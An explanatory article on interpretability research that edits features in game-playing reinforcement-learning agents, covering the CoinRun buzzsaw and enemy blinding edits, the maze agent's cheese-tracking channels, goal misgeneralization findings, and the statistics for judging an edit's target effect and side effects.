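# Editing the features of game-playing agents that see: what the CoinRun and maze experiments show about targeted correction

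## The games, the agents and the parts of a network that can be edited

Feature editing is a technique from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A researcher finds a part of a network that responds to something recognisable in the input, changes a few numbers there by hand without further training, and compares the network's behaviour before and after. The founding experiments on game-playing agents date from 2020 and 2023. They bear on whether somebody can correct one kind of mistake by changing the part of the network responsible, without changing the rest of the agent's behaviour.

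The agents in those experiments were trained with reinforcement learning. The agent is a program that acts in a game and occasionally receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions leading to reward become more likely. More training is also the ordinary way to correct a mistake, but it adjusts the whole network at once, and nobody can predict what else will change. An edit might have narrower effects, but this has to be measured. Games are convenient for that because a computer can play ten thousand levels and count every death.

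### Two games without fixed levels

Both games use procedural generation, in which an algorithm assembles each level from random numbers within certain rules, to stop agents from learning levels by heart. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues showed how readily agents memorise levels in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper that introduced CoinRun. With 100 training levels, the better of two network designs finished 99 per cent of those levels but only 67 per cent of levels it had never met. With 16,000 training levels, both figures were about 98 per cent. An agent that meets a new level every time can't rely on a memorised route and more or less has to recognise objects such as buzzsaws, which makes these games a good place to look for parts of a network that respond to objects.

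CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin is at the far right. The level between them contains stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, boxes to climb on, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching a hazard kills the character immediately. A level ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives a reward. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on the character, so most of the level is usually out of view. Because a single image doesn't show speed, the original version of the game paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades of grey encode the character's horizontal and vertical velocity.

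The maze game comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). (Procgen's version of CoinRun leaves out the velocity squares, which makes it considerably harder.) A mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze to reach the only piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the algorithm that builds them leaves no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. If the cheese lies off the route to the top-right corner, the paths to the cheese and the corner therefore split at a single square, called the decision square, where an observer can see which way the mouse is heading.

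Researchers still use these games. The experiments in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) run on the Procgen suite, including CoinRun.

### From an image to a move

The agents' networks are convolutional, a design made for images. The basic operation takes a small grid of weights, known as a filter, and slides it across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Here is a picture of nine pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, with a filter of four weights and the result:

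```
picture      filter      channel
0  0  1      -1  1       0  2
0  0  1      -1  1       0  2
0  0  1
```

The filter covers only dark pixels at the left-hand positions, and the sum is 0. It covers a dark column beside a bright one at the right-hand positions, and the sum is 2. The grid of sums is a channel, and each number in it is an activation. This channel responds only to a dark area with a bright area on its right, and the 2s appear where that edge is in the picture.

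A layer consists of many such channels, each with its own filter. Each filter in the next layer runs over all the channels of the previous one, usually after a step that turns negative sums into zeros, so later channels can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and eventually to something like a coin. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with every image.

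The last layers turn activations into a choice of move. In a simplified example, the agent has only two moves, and one late activation *b* equals 2 when a buzzsaw lies just ahead and 0 when none does. The network gives "jump" a score of 1.5 × *b* and "run" a constant score of 1. To convert these scores to probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With a buzzsaw ahead, the scores are 3 and 1, and the agent jumps with probability 0.88. Without one, the scores are 0 and 1, and the probability of jumping is 0.27. The agent draws its move at random according to these probabilities, so a network that works correctly can still jump at the wrong time.

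Networks of this kind also output a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come. In CoinRun, where only the coin gives reward, it amounts to the probability of finishing the level, reduced somewhat for delay. In the toy network it might be 0.9 − 0.1 × *b*, so a buzzsaw lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7. Training uses the value estimate (the "critic") to judge which of the policy's (the "actor's") moves turned out better than expected. After training, the value estimate is not used to choose moves.

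An editor can intervene in the same toy network by changing either its weights or its activations. If the editor changes the 1.5, which is a weight, to 0, the agent jumps with probability 0.27 whether or not there is a buzzsaw. This change applies to every image in every level until somebody reverses it. To edit the activations, the editor runs the network as far as *b*, overwrites the 2 with a 0, and then runs the remaining layers. The result is the same for that image, but the weights are unchanged, so the edit doesn't affect the next image. The editor can also write a 2 when there is no buzzsaw, which will probably make the agent jump anyway.

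Editing activations can be equivalent to editing weights. Adding the same fixed amount to an activation on every image has the same effect as changing one of the network's constant terms, which is a weight. In practice, though, the 2020 CoinRun experiments changed weights to stop the agent from detecting a hazard, while the 2023 maze experiments changed activations as the mouse moved through the maze.

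### The two networks

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues edited a CoinRun network that they had trained themselves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the maze network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper about agents that learn the wrong goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then edited that network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

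| | CoinRun network | Maze network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one 64 × 64 image of the character's surroundings | one 64 × 64 image of the whole maze |
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 15 |
| Memory of earlier images | none | none |
| Moves | 9, three of which do nothing | 4 directions and doing nothing |
| Training | about 2 billion steps, with levels generated afresh | 200 million steps on 100,000 levels |
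| Place of the reward in training | far right end of the level | random free square within the top-right 5 × 5 |

To make their CoinRun network easier to inspect, Hilton's group started from a standard design, reduced the number of convolutional layers, and removed the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass the layer. Without them, information about an image has to pass through every layer in turn. The maze network kept its residual connections and has 3.5 million parameters. Mini and colleagues intervened about halfway through it, where a single image produces 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations each, or 32,768 numbers.

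Both agents play well on the kind of level they trained on. The CoinRun agent fails about 1 level in 200, and Hilton's group could usually work out why. Often it failed because it has no memory. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent had drifted too far right to avoid it. These failures are lapses of skill, and the mistakes agents make on altered levels are more instructive.

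### The moved coin and the moved cheese

An agent can fail in unfamiliar surroundings by becoming incompetent. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by altering the contrast of the CoinRun image, so that the agent receives corrupted pictures. An agent can also stay competent but go to the wrong place, which they call goal misgeneralization. This requires a training game in which two goals always coincide. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward, and nothing in training favoured the goal the designers intended.

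To separate the coin from the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues placed it at random accessible spots. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over chasms, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result with the coin in the middle of the level. Langosco's group also tested Hilton's published network, which ran past the coin too, although their modified game lacked the velocity squares that the network had seen in training.

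Raw success rates can hide whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent heading right will often hit it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that proposes a training remedy, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a policy that picked at random among rightward moves.

To see what the agent pursues instead of the coin, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it to the right. Its value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The actor had therefore learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", and neither had learned the coin as a goal. Judging an edit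 to such a network by the value estimate alone could mislead, since the agent's moves may not follow that estimate. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, found signs that the internal state of its CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all, in which case there would be no coin feature to strengthen.

Langosco and colleagues also defined the distinction between incompetence and misdirected competence mathematically. For a path τ, p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would take it, averaged over the possible goals. p_dev(τ) is the probability that a "device", a rule from observations to actions, would take it, averaged over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new setting is low but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a grid world small enough for the calculation,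 simulated paths that led to the goal's old position were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a familiar route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers diagnose goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by watching the agent play.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested the maze version. When Langosco's group kept the cheese in the top-right corner throughout training and then moved it, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The group then trained networks with the cheese placed in progressively larger regions, and Mini and colleagues chose the one trained with a 5 by 5 region. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and excluded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached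 the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, went to the corner in others, and settled somewhere else in a few.

Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used three distances to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those same two squares. The model was right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Mini and colleagues emphasise the straight-line distance from the decision square, which ought not to matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls, and they take its effect to mean that visual closeness draws the mouse in. The evidence for that is thin, since the model still reached 81.7 per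 cent without this distance. The distance from the cheese to the corner contributed most to the model's accuracy, which fell to 75.9 per cent without it.

Features other than position can also mislead an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, and when they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A further agent, rewarded for opening chests with keys, hoarded keys when they became plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) continues this work with a new version of the cheese-in-the-corner maze, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that look for coloured shapes in rebuilt mazes, which sometimes also contain a distractor object.

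### Four measures of an edit

Judging an edit takes more than one measurement, because switching off an entire layer would stop an agent from dodging buzzsaws but would also stop it from doing anything else.

The target effect is how much the edit changes the behaviour it was meant to change. For an agent blinded to buzzsaws, this is the increase in deaths by buzzsaw. For a mouse steered away from cheese, it is the decrease in the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

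A side effect is an unintended change in behaviour, such as extra deaths from enemies after an edit aimed at buzzsaws. Side effects are easy to miss. If an edit doubled an agent's failure rate from 1 level in 200 to 2 in 200, a test of 200 levels would show about one extra failure, which could easily be put down to chance. How far a finding of "no side effects" can be trusted depends on the number of levels tested and the range of behaviours measured.

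Completeness is how close the edit comes to the effect of really removing or moving the object in the game. In CoinRun the experimenter can make the buzzsaws invisible but still deadly. In the maze it is enough to take the cheese away, or to put it on another square. As a fraction:

completeness = (rate after the edit − original rate) / (rate after the real change − original rate)

If buzzsaws kill the original agent in 1 per cent of levels when they are visible and 21 per cent when they are invisible, and visible buzzsaws kill the edited agent in 11 per cent, the edit is 50 per cent complete, because it causes half the increase in deaths that invisibility does. An edit can have a large target effect but low completeness, in which case some other part of the network is still responding to the object.

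An edit transfers if it works in a level, network or game other than the one it was worked out in. Some of these transfers are much harder than others. A weight edit is present in every level because the network uses the same weights throughout, though its effect may vary. An activation edit computed in one maze may depend on where the cheese was in that maze. Another network will have its channels in a different order, even with the same design and the same game, so a channel number from one network is of no use in the other. At best, the method of finding the channel transfers between networks.

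An edit can do well on all four measures and still make the agent play worse, as an edit that blinds it to a hazard is bound to do.

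## What counts as a feature, and how the editable ones were found

A convolutional layer produces one activation per channel at each position in the image. If a layer has three channels, the activations at some position might be 0, 4 and 1. A direction is a list of coefficients, one per channel, and the response along it is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient. For the direction (0, 1, 0), the response is 4, the activation of the second channel. For (0, 0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8, a blend of two channels. Applying the same coefficients at every position gives a grid of responses. If the responses are high wherever there is a buzzsaw, researchers call the direction a buzzsaw feature.

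Naming a direction after buzzsaws implies that it responds to buzzsaws, that its response affects the network's output, and that it carries no other information. Someone editing the network needs all three to be true. If the response doesn't affect the output, removing the direction won't have the intended effect. If the direction also carries information about platforms, removing it will probably have side effects. But researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, and those images are evidence only of what it responds to.

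A feature can respond to something without having much effect on the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both properties in language models. They took their features from sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the words that activate it match the words associated with it, and an output score, for how far strengthening it makes the model produce those associated words. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". When they discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three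 times as well.

### Tracing the CoinRun agent's value estimate back to objects

Hilton's group first tried a standard method for finding out what a network responds to, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise a chosen activation. For image classifiers this produces recognisable textures and shapes, but for the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. The group thinks this happened because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. A network can pick out a buzzsaw from a small configuration of pixels, and this shortcut works on images from the game but gives unpredictable results on artificial ones.

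They therefore used real images from play, and looked at which patches activated each direction most. To find out which responses mattered, they traced the value estimate back to a hidden layer called 2b, the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. The method is integrated gradients. It cuts the network in two at that layer, so that the first part turns an image into activations *a* and the second part, *F*, turns those activations into the value estimate. The share of the estimate that belongs to a single activation *aᵢ* is then

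attribution of *aᵢ* = *aᵢ* × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*aᵢ*)(α*a*) dα

The method scales all the activations in the layer together from zero to their real values, with α as the fraction of those values reached. It measures how sensitive the value estimate is to *aᵢ* at each stage, averages those sensitivities, and multiplies the average by *aᵢ*. Hilton's group approximated the integral with ten stages, from α = 0.1 to α = 1.

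A simpler method would measure the sensitivity only at the end of the path, where the activations have their real values, but this can give badly wrong attributions. Suppose that an activation *b* equals 2 when a buzzsaw is near, and that the value estimate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.8 as *b* rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.8. At *b* = 2 the estimate no longer changes with *b*, so the simpler method gives the buzzsaw an attribution of 0. The sensitivity is −0.1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is −0.05. Multiplying this by 2 gives −0.1, which matches the buzzsaw's effect on the estimate. The attributions of all the activations in the layer always add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), the value estimate minus what it would be if all those activations were 0. A positive attribution means that a feature, such as a coin, raises the estimate, and a negative one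 means that a feature, such as an enemy, lowers it.

This still leaves 32 numbers for every position in every image. The group reduced them to a few directions with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand images from play and arranged the attributions in a table *M*, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. The algorithm finds two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is close to *M* (*M* ≈ *WH*). Each of the few rows of *H* is a direction, and *W* records how much of each direction is present at each position. Because attributions can be negative, the group first split them into positive and negative parts. A row (0.03, −0.02) becomes two rows, (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02), and the factorization treats both the same way.

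When the group factorized the attributions into four directions, the patches that activated them most showed buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Each direction had close to a single non-zero coefficient, so the procedure had roughly picked out four of the 32 channels. The group later blinded the agent to a hazard by removing such a direction from the next layer's input. They also factorized the activations themselves into 16 directions, and got many features of less obvious importance, such as the left edges of boxes, the ends of platforms and the edge of the screen. Factorizing attributions favours features that affect the value estimate over features that merely respond to something.

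The attributions need to be read with caution. They concern the value estimate, and the moved-coin experiments showed that an agent's moves can follow something else. Some also had the wrong sign. In one image, the buzzsaw channel had a positive attribution at one position and a negative attribution right beside it. Hilton's group suspect that this happens because some features of the game occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the end of the level should raise the value estimate by 2 per cent, the network can add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 per cent for coins and subtract 1 per cent for walls. Both solutions predict equally well in training, but they produce quite different attributions.

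More generally, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients and related methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem applies to methods whose attributions add up to the change in output and which, for a sum of two functions, give the sum of the two attributions. It shows what can happen in moderately rich classes of models, not that the CoinRun attributions were wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that once the question is concrete, running the model repeatedly can beat many complicated attribution methods. Removing a supposed buzzsaw feature and counting deaths by buzzsaw is a direct test of this kind, so I put more weight on the edits than on the attributions that suggested them.

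### Why only one layer gave clear features

All of these features come from layer 2b. Hilton's group found the other four convolutional layers much harder to interpret. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour configurations, and the later ones of mixtures of combinations of objects. The network's design is part of the reason. Of the group's simplifications, cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to five seemed to matter most, because it concentrated the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them over several, mixed in with less readable features.

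The group also noticed that layer 2b detects objects and their locations, and that CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules of motion, which never vary. From this the group formed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features for some aspect of the game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training. The argument for "only if" is that a network trained without enough variety can memorise and doesn't need general features. The group expect the "if" half to hold often but not always, because variety alone can't produce a feature for something irrelevant to the task.

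To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each size. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each network on whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The group also tested each network on 10,000 unseen levels. For each training-set size, the table averages the two networks' success rates and the four sets of judgements.

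| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, but they did so in different ways. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

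Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the networks got noticeably better at unseen levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. Nearly all the improvement in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. These results are compatible with a hypothesis about data being "diverse enough", but they don't show where the threshold is. The judgements of interpretability are also rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 per cent interpretable.

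Hilton's group acknowledge that the judges, who weren't told the number of training levels, could guess it from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also acknowledge that they stopped making judgements once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They tried to exploit the hypothesis by retraining the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, but the method that starts from noise still produced only clouds of colour.

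Evidence from image classifiers suggests that more data do not always make a network easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit of a network, then asked which of two further images would activate it more. Across nine networks and 767 units, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Networks trained on 400 million images did no better overall than networks trained on one million. In the networks with more data, however, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones, so the data may have affected where the interpretable units were. These results do not test the diversity hypothesis directly, because even the smaller collection of photographs is far more varied than CoinRun.

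### Eleven channels found by eye

The search in the maze network was much less formal. Mini and colleagues had recorded the activations for the same maze with and without cheese, and team member Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese, with no other effect that Grietzer noticed. The team then moved the cheese in a maze editor while watching the activations, and found that 11 of the 128 channels at that point in the network visibly followed it.

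Following the cheese is evidence of a response. To test whether the channels matter, and whether they carry anything else, the team used resampling, which replaces activations with those from another input. The hypothesis was that the 11 channels depend only on the position of the cheese. If so, it should be possible to replace their activations with those from a completely different maze, provided the cheese is in the same place, and the mouse should behave as before. The test has four steps:

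1. Take a maze, and generate a second maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on the second maze and record the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on the first maze, stop halfway, and overwrite the 11 channels with the recorded activations.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of the moves with the original ones.

For comparison, Mini and colleagues repeated the procedure with the cheese somewhere else in the second maze. Over 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels evidently affect the move, largely because they carry information about where the cheese is. They also carry some information about the rest of the maze, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was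 in the same place. Even with the cheese elsewhere, one shouldn't expect the move to change every time, because the new cheese position may require the same move as the old one, or the mouse may be heading for the corner anyway.

A second version of the test gave weaker results. The team measured the average change in move probabilities across all free squares in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

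| Average change in move probabilities | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis also predicts a figure near zero in the top left cell, and the actual figure is 0.88 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the change that a random cheese position causes. It is even larger than the figure for the randomly chosen channels, which nobody had predicted would be near zero. Mini and colleagues concede that the results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely right.

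They offer two explanations. The first is that the channels they selected happen to have a large influence on behaviour in general, so disturbing them in any way has more effect. A small comparison supports this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere, while for channel 52, picked at random, both figures were 0.06 per cent. The second is that an average over all squares can hide a large change at a few important ones. This seems plausible, since most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has little to decide, and the test at decision squares gave a clearer result. Even so, it is fairer to say that these channels mainly track the cheese than that they track nothing else.

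The 11 channels also don't all have the same function. Channels 55 and 42 both follow the cheese, but the team used integrated gradients and found signs that later layers use the two channels very differently. The team could not have seen this by looking at the activations alone, because they don't show how later layers use them.

Both searches ended with single channels. This makes editing convenient, but training doesn't guarantee that a feature will sit in a single channel. Later studies of game-playing agents have had mixed results. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles and reports that single channels identified the agent's actions better than sparse-autoencoder features did, by an average of 5.9 per cent on a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. However, *How does an agent with multiple goals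 choose a target* describes an agent whose channels are shared between several kinds of object.

### How far to trust a label

Hilton's group labeled their features by hand after looking at the patches with the strongest responses. One of the 16 features from the activations is labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Every example patch contains a buzzsaw, but Hilton later pointed out that during play the feature often responds to platforms without buzzsaws. This can happen if, for example, a platform adds 1 to the response and a buzzsaw adds 0.2. A bare platform then scores 1 and a platform with a buzzsaw scores 1.2, so the top examples all contain buzzsaws even though the feature mostly detects platforms.

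*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) divides most faulty labels into those that are too generic, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs, and those that are too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. "Buzzsaw" alone would have been too specific here. The paper also describes the case where all the top examples share something that doesn't activate the unit by itself. Exposing that error requires examples with middling responses rather than more top examples, and people are bad at predicting middling responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test images with images from even the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, people's accuracy fell sharply. The units people understood best in the easier test were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder test.

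A label can also fail when the game changes. Langosco's group repeated the CoinRun analysis on levels with the coin moved, and no longer found a feature that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features had coins among their top examples, but alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground. Hilton replied that the group had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions, so a direction that still responded to coins could have dropped out of the selection because it now had less effect on the value estimate. The coin feature may have stopped responding to coins or begun to affect the value estimate less, and Hilton thought it was probably some of both.

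Even in ordinary levels, the coin feature responded to more than coins. To check whether features respond to different things in different parts of the image, Hilton's group found the image that produced the strongest response at each position. On the right-hand side, the coin feature responded to coins. In the top left corner, it responded to the square that encodes horizontal velocity when that square was white, meaning that the agent was moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so one channel can carry both signals without mixing them up. Removing this direction at every position would interfere with the agent's reading of its own speed as well as its detection of coins.

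## Blinding the CoinRun agent to a hazard

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited two copies of their CoinRun network to check the labels they had given its features. One copy was meant to be blind to buzzsaws and the other to enemies moving left.

The group found four directions by factorizing attributions but published edits for only two. The other two looked less suitable because the coin direction also responds to the agent's speed, and the "agent or enemy moving right" direction responds to the agent itself. The results therefore come from the two directions that were more likely to be removed cleanly.

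### Removing a direction from the weights

At each position in the image, layer 2b produces a list of 32 activations, *a*. The edit takes away the part of *a* that lies along the feature's direction *v* and keeps the rest. The matrix that does this is an orthogonal projection:

P = I − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squares of *v*'s coefficients, and *vv*ᵀ is the table with *vᵢvⱼ* in row *i* and column *j*. Applied to the activations, this gives

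P*a* = *a* − ((*v* · *a*) / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

where *v* · *a* is the response along *v*. After the projection that response is exactly 0, and anything perpendicular to *v* survives intact.

Suppose that a layer has only two channels, one for buzzsaws and one for platforms, and that the direction to be removed is a blend of them, *v* = (3, 1). Then ‖*v*‖² = 10, and

```
P  =   0.1  -0.3
      -0.3   0.9
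```

At a platform with a buzzsaw on it, the activations might be (2, 4). The response along *v* = (3, 1) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the projection subtracts 10/10 × (3, 1) and leaves (−1, 3).

Hilton's group built the projection into the weights of the next layer instead of applying it to the activations. That layer computes weighted sums of the activations, *w* · *a*, and because P is symmetric, *w* · (P*a*) = (P*w*) · *a*. Multiplying the weights by P once therefore has the same effect as projecting the activations on every image. With *w* = (4, 3), the edited weights are (−0.5, 1.5). Applied to the activations (2, 4), they give −1 + 6 = 5. The original weights applied to the projected activations (−1, 3) give the same result, −4 + 9 = 5.

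In the real network, the next layer's filters cover 5 by 5 positions, and at each position a 32 by 32 matrix of weights connects the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. The group multiplied all 25 matrices by the same P and changed nothing else. The network has no residual connections, so these weights are the only route from layer 2b to the later layers, and the edit removes the direction from what the network uses to compute both its moves and its value estimate.

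How cleanly this works depends on *v*. The table gives the next layer's weighted sum in the two-channel example when *v* is the blended direction (3, 1) and when it is the buzzsaw channel alone, (1, 0).

| | Weights | Platform with buzzsaw (2, 4) | Bare platform (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3) | 20 | 12 |
| After removing (3, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 5 | 6 |
| After removing (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 12 | 12 |

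Removing the blended direction halves the sum for a bare platform, even though that platform has no buzzsaw. Removing the buzzsaw channel doesn't change the sum for a bare platform, and it gives a platform with a buzzsaw that same sum, as blinding should.

A direction with a single non-zero coefficient, such as (1, 0), is called one-hot. For a one-hot direction, P multiplies one channel's weights by 0 and all the others by 1, so the procedure amounts to deleting one input channel. In the CoinRun network this would set 800 of the next layer's 25,600 filter weights to zero. The group's directions were close to one-hot. A small extra coefficient causes a roughly proportional disturbance. With *v* = (1, 0.1), for example, the sum for the bare platform falls from 12 to 10.3.

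The algebra also limits side effects to images in which something activates the direction *v*. If the response along *v* is 0 at every position in an image, the edited network produces exactly the same output as the original. A buzzsaw could activate a buzzsaw direction, but so could something else that happens to share the channel.

Blended directions are a familiar problem in language models. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a program that screens job applications. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender from the program's representations can also remove information about a person's profession. Their remedy is an oblique projection, which removes the unwanted concept but preserves the covariance between the representations and a label that someone must choose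 beforehand. In the two-channel example, such a projection can still send (3, 1) to zero but leave (0, 1) unchanged, so the bare platform keeps its sum of 12.

Zero can also be the wrong replacement. Suppose a channel's value is 5 when there is no buzzsaw and 7 when there is one. The next layer has adapted to values around 5, so a 0 would be unusual and could disrupt any of the agent's behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) avoids this by replacing the response along a direction with its average over a dataset. In CoinRun, zero was probably a reasonable choice because each layer turns negative sums into zeros, so a channel that detects an occasional object is likely to be at or near 0 most of the time.

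### Deaths in 10,000 levels

The group ran the original agent and the two edited ones on 10,000 levels each and, whenever an agent failed, recorded what it had hit. Each 0.01 per cent in the published results is therefore one level.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 37 (0.37%) | 1,276 (12.76%) | 36 (0.36%) |
| Enemy moving left | 16 (0.16%) | 16 (0.16%) | 469 (4.69%) |
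| Enemy moving right | 12 (0.12%) | 8 (0.08%) | 97 (0.97%) |
| Multiple or other | 8 (0.08%) | 5 (0.05%) | 7 (0.07%) |
| All failures | 73 | 1,305 | 609 |

(The original agent's 73 failures are about 1 level in 137, somewhat worse than the 1 in 200 that the group gives as its general failure rate.)

Editing the agent to blind it to buzzsaws increased its deaths by buzzsaw 34-fold, and editing it to blind it to left-moving enemies increased its deaths by those enemies 29-fold. A comparison with invisible buzzsaws showed that the blindness was still only partial. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the edits were "successful and targeted", with no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities.

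That conclusion depends on how much these counts vary by chance. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, and the difference between two such counts, *x* and *y*, by about √(*x* + *y*). Deaths by buzzsaw changed by 1,239 after the buzzsaw edit, and the noise is about 36, so chance cannot explain the change. Failures from all other causes fell from 36 to 29, which is within the noise of about 8 and in the harmless direction, so the buzzsaw edit passes.

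It passes because the test found no side effect, but that doesn't show that there is none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, and recommends confidence intervals among other remedies. Here the 95 per cent interval for the change in other failures runs from about 23 fewer to 9 more per 10,000 levels. The test would almost certainly have detected a side effect of 50 extra failures per 10,000 levels, but it could easily have missed one of 5.

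Whether that is good enough depends on what the edit is for. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes equivalence testing, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. This evidence is enough to accept the buzzsaw edit if 20 extra failures in 10,000 levels would be tolerable, but a limit of 5 would require testing more levels.

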